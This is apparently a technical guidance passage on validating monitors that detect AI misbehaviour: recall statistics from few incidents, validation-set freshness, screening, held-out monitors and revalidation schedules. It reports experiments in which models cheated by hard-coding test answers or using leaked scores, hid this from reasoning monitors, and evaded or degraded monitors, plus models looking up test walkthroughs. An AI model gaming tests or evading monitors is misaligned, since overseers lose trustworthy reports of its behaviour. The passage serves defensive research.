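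With only ten real incidents, the developer should use them all to test a monitor it has already chosen by other means. If that monitor catches all ten, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall is above 74%. If it misses one, the limit falls to 61%. If the developer instead tests 50 monitors on the ten incidents and one catches them all, the developer can be 95% confident only that this monitor's recall is above 50%. These limits assume that the ten attacks are unrelated.

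Testing a monitor on ten incidents can give much stronger evidence that it is bad than that it is good. A monitor with 95% recall would miss three or more of the ten only about 1% of the time. If a developer expects 95% recall based on tests with synthetic attacks, and the monitor misses three of ten real ones, the developer has strong evidence that the estimate was too high.

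## How fresh must the validation set be?

A large enough validation set can still mislead if its cases are no longer fresh. Freshness depends less on the cases' age than on what has happened since the developer collected them. Forty incidents that nobody has opened for a year may still work as well as new ones, but an afternoon of rewriting prompts to improve results on them may make them unreliable.

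### Three ways in which labelled cases age

A validation set is overused when the developer has based too many decisions on it, which inflates the chosen monitor's score. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* reports this problem in medical AI. Researchers retrained five kinds of learning algorithm over several rounds and tested them on the same small dataset each time, and the measured AUROC rose well above the true value. Thresholdout reduced the bias but made the estimates less certain.

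Cases that leak into training data can affect the monitored models as well as the monitors. A monitored model that trained on the incidents may learn what the tests look like. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, notes that training on a test's format alone can raise a model's score. Models can also find the answers during a test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found models searching the internet for walkthroughs of hacking challenges.

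The monitored models can also change, and a monitor's recall depends on them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor. On a set of programming problems, recall was 1.4% for the starting model and 37.4% for the trained ones. Recall for the trained models was still 35.6% after removal of passages in which the reasoning merely copied the answer. This training was meant to raise recall, but training a model for some other purpose could also lower it sharply.

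Each kind of ageing has its own test and remedy:

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse | The chosen monitor does better on used cases than on unused ones from the same source, but an untuned monitor doesn't | Fresh cases of the same kind |
| Leakage | Even an untuned monitor does better on the old cases, or a search finds them in the training data | Fresh cases, kept out of training data |
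| Change in the monitored model | The monitor does worse on the new model's transcripts than on fresh ones from the old model | Cases from the new model |

An untuned monitor might also do better on the old cases because they are easier, a familiar problem with new test sets for old benchmarks. The developer can check this with a language model trained before any of the incidents happened. That model can't have seen them, so if it also does better on the old cases, those cases are probably easier.

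Fresh cases from the old model correct for overuse and leakage because they played no part in any decision or training run. They don't correct for a change in the monitored model. Suppose a monitor has a measured recall of 93% on overused or leaked cases, but its true recall is 80% on the model that produced them and 60% on the newest model. Fresh cases from the old model would bring the estimate down to about 80%. Collecting more of them would not reveal the 60% recall, because they don't show how the new model misbehaves.

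With few incidents, all of these tests are weak. If the chosen monitor catches 37 of 40 used incidents and 32 of 40 unused ones, its measured recall is 12.5 points lower on the unused ones. But a monitor that was equally good on both sets would show a drop at least this large about 10% of the time by chance.

### Using a monitor to decide which models to trust

Developers can also use a monitor to test a new model before deploying it. Some people worry that this ruins the monitor as training against it would, but more slowly. The counterargument is that screening finished models is a different kind of selection from training.

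Training against a monitor means penalising the model whenever the monitor flags it. Training keeps changes that reduce the penalty, and hiding misbehaviour reduces it just as stopping does. If hiding takes a smaller change, training will tend to turn bad models that the monitor catches into bad models that it misses, so a pass is almost no evidence that the model behaves well.

Screening means keeping the monitor out of training, using it to test the finished model, and discarding the model if it fails. Suppose 20% of the models a developer trains are bad, and the monitor flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Of 1,000 models, 40 of the 200 bad ones and 760 of the 800 good ones pass. So 40 of the 800 models that pass, or 5%, are bad.

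If the developer keeps drawing new models at random until one passes, the passing model has a 5% chance of being bad, whether it took one attempt or ten. Each attempt is independent, so the passing model is a random draw from the models that would pass. If training against the monitor taught every bad model to evade it, the chance would be 20%, the same as with no monitor.

If recall is overestimated, this calculation understates the share of bad models among those that pass. If the monitor really catches only 65% of bad models, 70 of the 830 models that pass are bad, or about 8%. The initial share of bad models can matter even more. If half of all models are bad, 17% of those that pass are bad even with a recall of 80%.

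### Why the search for a good model isn't random

When a model fails, developers usually investigate the failure and change the training to prevent it, rather than drawing another model at random. The monitor's verdicts therefore influence the next model.

Suppose the developer repairs each failed model until it passes, but some repairs only hide the problem from the monitor instead of fixing it. Of 1,000 models, 40 are bad and pass on the first try, and another 160 are bad and fail. If every repair is a real fix, only the original 40 bad models remain, or 4%. If half of the repairs only hide the problem, 120 bad models remain, or 12%. If all of them do, all 200 remain, or 20%. In this example, repairing is safer than redrawing only if it hides fewer than one problem in 16.

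The share of repairs that only hide the problem probably varies with the method. Removing a faulty reward from training is more likely to fix the problem than training the model on transcripts the monitor flagged. The developer can't derive this share from the screening argument or measure it with the same monitor.

Redrawing is also less safe than it seems if the models share a flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer's training method makes every model bad, and an 80% chance that it makes every model good. If the first model passes, it has a 5% chance of being bad. If a model passes after one earlier model has failed, the chance is 46%, and after two failures it is 93%. The number of attempts matters a great deal in this case, because each failure is evidence that the method makes bad models. Real training methods probably lie somewhere between this case and fully independent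 draws.

The bad models that pass screening tend to be those whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. If the developer then uses the same monitor to watch the deployed model, the monitor's recall is likely to be lower than it was on the validation set. A second monitor that misses different kinds of misbehaviour would give more protection.

### Monitors kept out of training

A developer could train against one monitor and hold another back to check the result. Researchers tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on programming problems where it could cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. The model earned a reward for passing the test and lost part of that reward when a particular monitor flagged its work as suspicious.

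The researchers trained Qwen against one of six monitors at a time and measured what happened to the other five. Four of the monitors used prompted language models, Anthropic's Haiku 3 (initial AUROC 0.90) and a stronger DeepSeek model (0.99), each in one version that read only Qwen's output and another that also read its reasoning. The other two were probes.

They distinguished evasion from degradation. A model evades a monitor when its cheating looks less suspicious than before, so more of it falls below the alarm threshold. A monitor degrades when it gets worse at separating cheating from honest work. Lowering the threshold can correct for evasion alone, but it can't restore a degraded monitor's ability to tell the two apart.

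Holding a monitor out of training didn't always protect it. Training against a probe degraded all the language-model monitors, and training against the weaker language-model monitors degraded the probes. But training against the stronger monitors made most of the others better at detecting cheating. The model rarely fooled the stronger monitors, but when it did lower their suspicion scores, the weaker monitors' scores fell by at least as much.

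The largest reported effect comes from a single run, in which Qwen was trained against the weaker monitor that read its reasoning. The stronger monitor that read the same reasoning wasn't used in training, but its AUROC still fell from 0.996 to 0.810. If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width, this would cut recall from about 92% to 14% at a false positive rate of 1%. By the end, the weaker monitors and the probes did no better than chance. Qwen had learned to state hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which lowered the weaker monitors' suspicion scores but raised the stronger monitors' scores for honest solutions too.

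These results are preliminary because the experiments covered one model and one kind of task, and many of the average effects had wide error bars. Most monitors also got slightly worse when Qwen trained without any monitor penalty, so some of the decline came from ordinary changes in Qwen's behaviour.

Another experiment held back tasks instead of monitors. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on three types of multiple-choice task that rewarded cheating, such as using leaked scores that the instructions said to ignore. They penalised the models for revealing the cheating in their reasoning, then tested them on a fourth type of task. In the clearest runs, the models also cheated on the new task, while a monitor reading their reasoning flagged almost nothing. The same thing happened when the penalty applied only to the summary after the reasoning. The researchers selected these runs from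 four repetitions, so they show only that the failure can happen.

Transcripts collected before such training wouldn't reveal the problem. They show the model's old behavior, so the monitor would score as well on them as before.

Monitorability can change even if the developer never trains against a monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models reason without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their written reasoning shows. OpenAI's researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026)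 reported that the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models were consistent with this expectation.

### A schedule for using and replacing cases

Makers of medical imaging software have a similar problem, because labelled scans are scarce and they want to reuse them. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in scans, discourages repeated use of test data but recommends controls for companies that want to reuse it anyway. AI developers could adapt these controls, which the table combines with the results on adaptive reuse and changing models.

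| Rule | What theory supports | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Log every use | Corrections for selection have to count every candidate tested | How much detail to record |
| Seal a reserve | Untouched cases give an unbiased estimate | How many incidents to seal |
| Limit the number of uses | Each result that influences a later choice weakens the guarantee | The exact limit |
| Replace cases in batches | The size of a batch determines the margin of error | When to retire old cases |
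| Revalidate after a model changes | Results for one model carry no guarantee for another | Which changes are large enough to matter |

The log should record who ran each test, which versions of the monitor and the monitored model they used, what results they saw and what they decided. It should include tests that nobody reported. UK AISI, for example, revised a monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated its miss rate on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand. With a log, readers could check whether the same cases had guided the revisions. If they had, the estimated miss rate would probably be too low.

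A reserved test set works only if the people who build monitors can't read it. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management*, describe a system that encrypts the test set so that only the people who label it can open it. Developers can study a separate validation set freely. The system compares each new model's error on the two sets, and a large gap means the developer needs a new validation set. The system also limits how much the developer can learn about the test set, and requests a new test set when it can no longer guarantee the result.

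Sealing also makes leakage less likely. The US standards agency NIST uses sealed data in a testing programme announced in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, model developers can't access the datasets. A company that seals its own incidents has to keep them out of its training data, and should check whether any outside provider whose models it uses may train on what it sends them.

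The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping 20% to 30% of cases for the final evaluation, but calls this a rule of thumb and says absolute numbers matter more. For a developer with 40 incidents, 20% is only eight. If a monitor caught all eight, the developer could be 95% confident only that its recall was above 69%. Holding out half of the incidents is more sensible for a set this small.

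How many times a validation set can be reused depends on its size. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) describes a system that tests each new version of a model and reveals only whether it passed. The user sets the number of tests in advance, such as 32, or about one a day for a month. When the tests run out, the user supplies a new test set and can use the old one for development. For 32 tests, estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 99.99% reliability takes 6,279 labelled cases.

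With 40 positives and 95% confidence, the same approach gives a margin of about 19 points for one test and 56 points for 32 tests. These are worst-case margins, so a second or third use might do little harm in practice. The FDA recommends "a small fixed limit" on how often a case can be used, but doesn't give a number. For a reserve of 20 incidents, the cautious limit is one decision. The developer should finalize the monitor before testing it, see only its overall score, and treat the incidents as used whatever the result.

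The developer can move used incidents to the development set, read them closely and write prompts to catch them while it collects a new batch. If it confirms five new incidents a month and seals them all, it can get a new estimate from 20 incidents every four months, with a typical error of about 9 points if recall is 80%. A batch of ten would take only two months to collect, but the typical error would be nearly 13 points. Checking the score after each new incident would be worse than waiting for a full batch, because the developer could stop whenever the result looked good.

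The FDA also advises companies to retire data from outdated equipment and to draw test cases at random from a database that grows over time. For a monitor, the equivalent is retiring data from models that the developer no longer runs. If a test has to mix previously used cases with unused ones, the FDA recommends reporting results separately for each group. For the reasons given earlier, a small gap between the two results is only weak evidence that reuse has not caused overfitting, but a large gap is a warning that it may have.

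### Revalidating when the monitored model changes

A new base model, a change in architecture or a substantial round of reinforcement learning should trigger revalidation, given what OpenAI found about their effects. So should any training that used a monitor's verdicts, even if the verdicts came from a different monitor. There is no theorem that determines how large a change must be to require revalidation. A model can also change without getting a new name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may compress a model or alter its settings in ways that overall scores don't reveal, so the log should record how the provider was running the model.

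The easiest check uses harmless transcripts, which a new model produces in large numbers as soon as people start using it. If the monitor's suspicion scores on them have shifted, the alarm threshold probably needs resetting. In the Qwen run with the largest effect, this check would have shown the stronger monitors giving higher suspicion scores to honest code. But it can't show that recall is unchanged, because a model could learn to hide its misbehaviour while its honest work stays the same.

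To measure recall, the developer needs positives from the new model, and at first there won't be any real ones. If it keeps the scenarios behind its synthetic attacks as well as the transcripts, it can run the new model through those scenarios. Comparing the monitor's recall on the old and new models' transcripts then gives an early sign of any decline. If the new model was trained on the scenarios, the developer has to write new ones. Real incidents can form the next sealed batch as they arrive, and even ten can be enough to show that a monitor has become much worse.

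A developer may also want to check a held-back monitor several times while a model is in training. In the Qwen experiments, monitors usually degraded gradually, so early checks could catch the problem before the end of a run. But each check is another use of the monitor, and a developer that adjusts the training whenever the monitor's score falls is beginning to train against it too. The developer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance when to check and what result would stop the run, and by keeping another monitor that nobody consults until the end.
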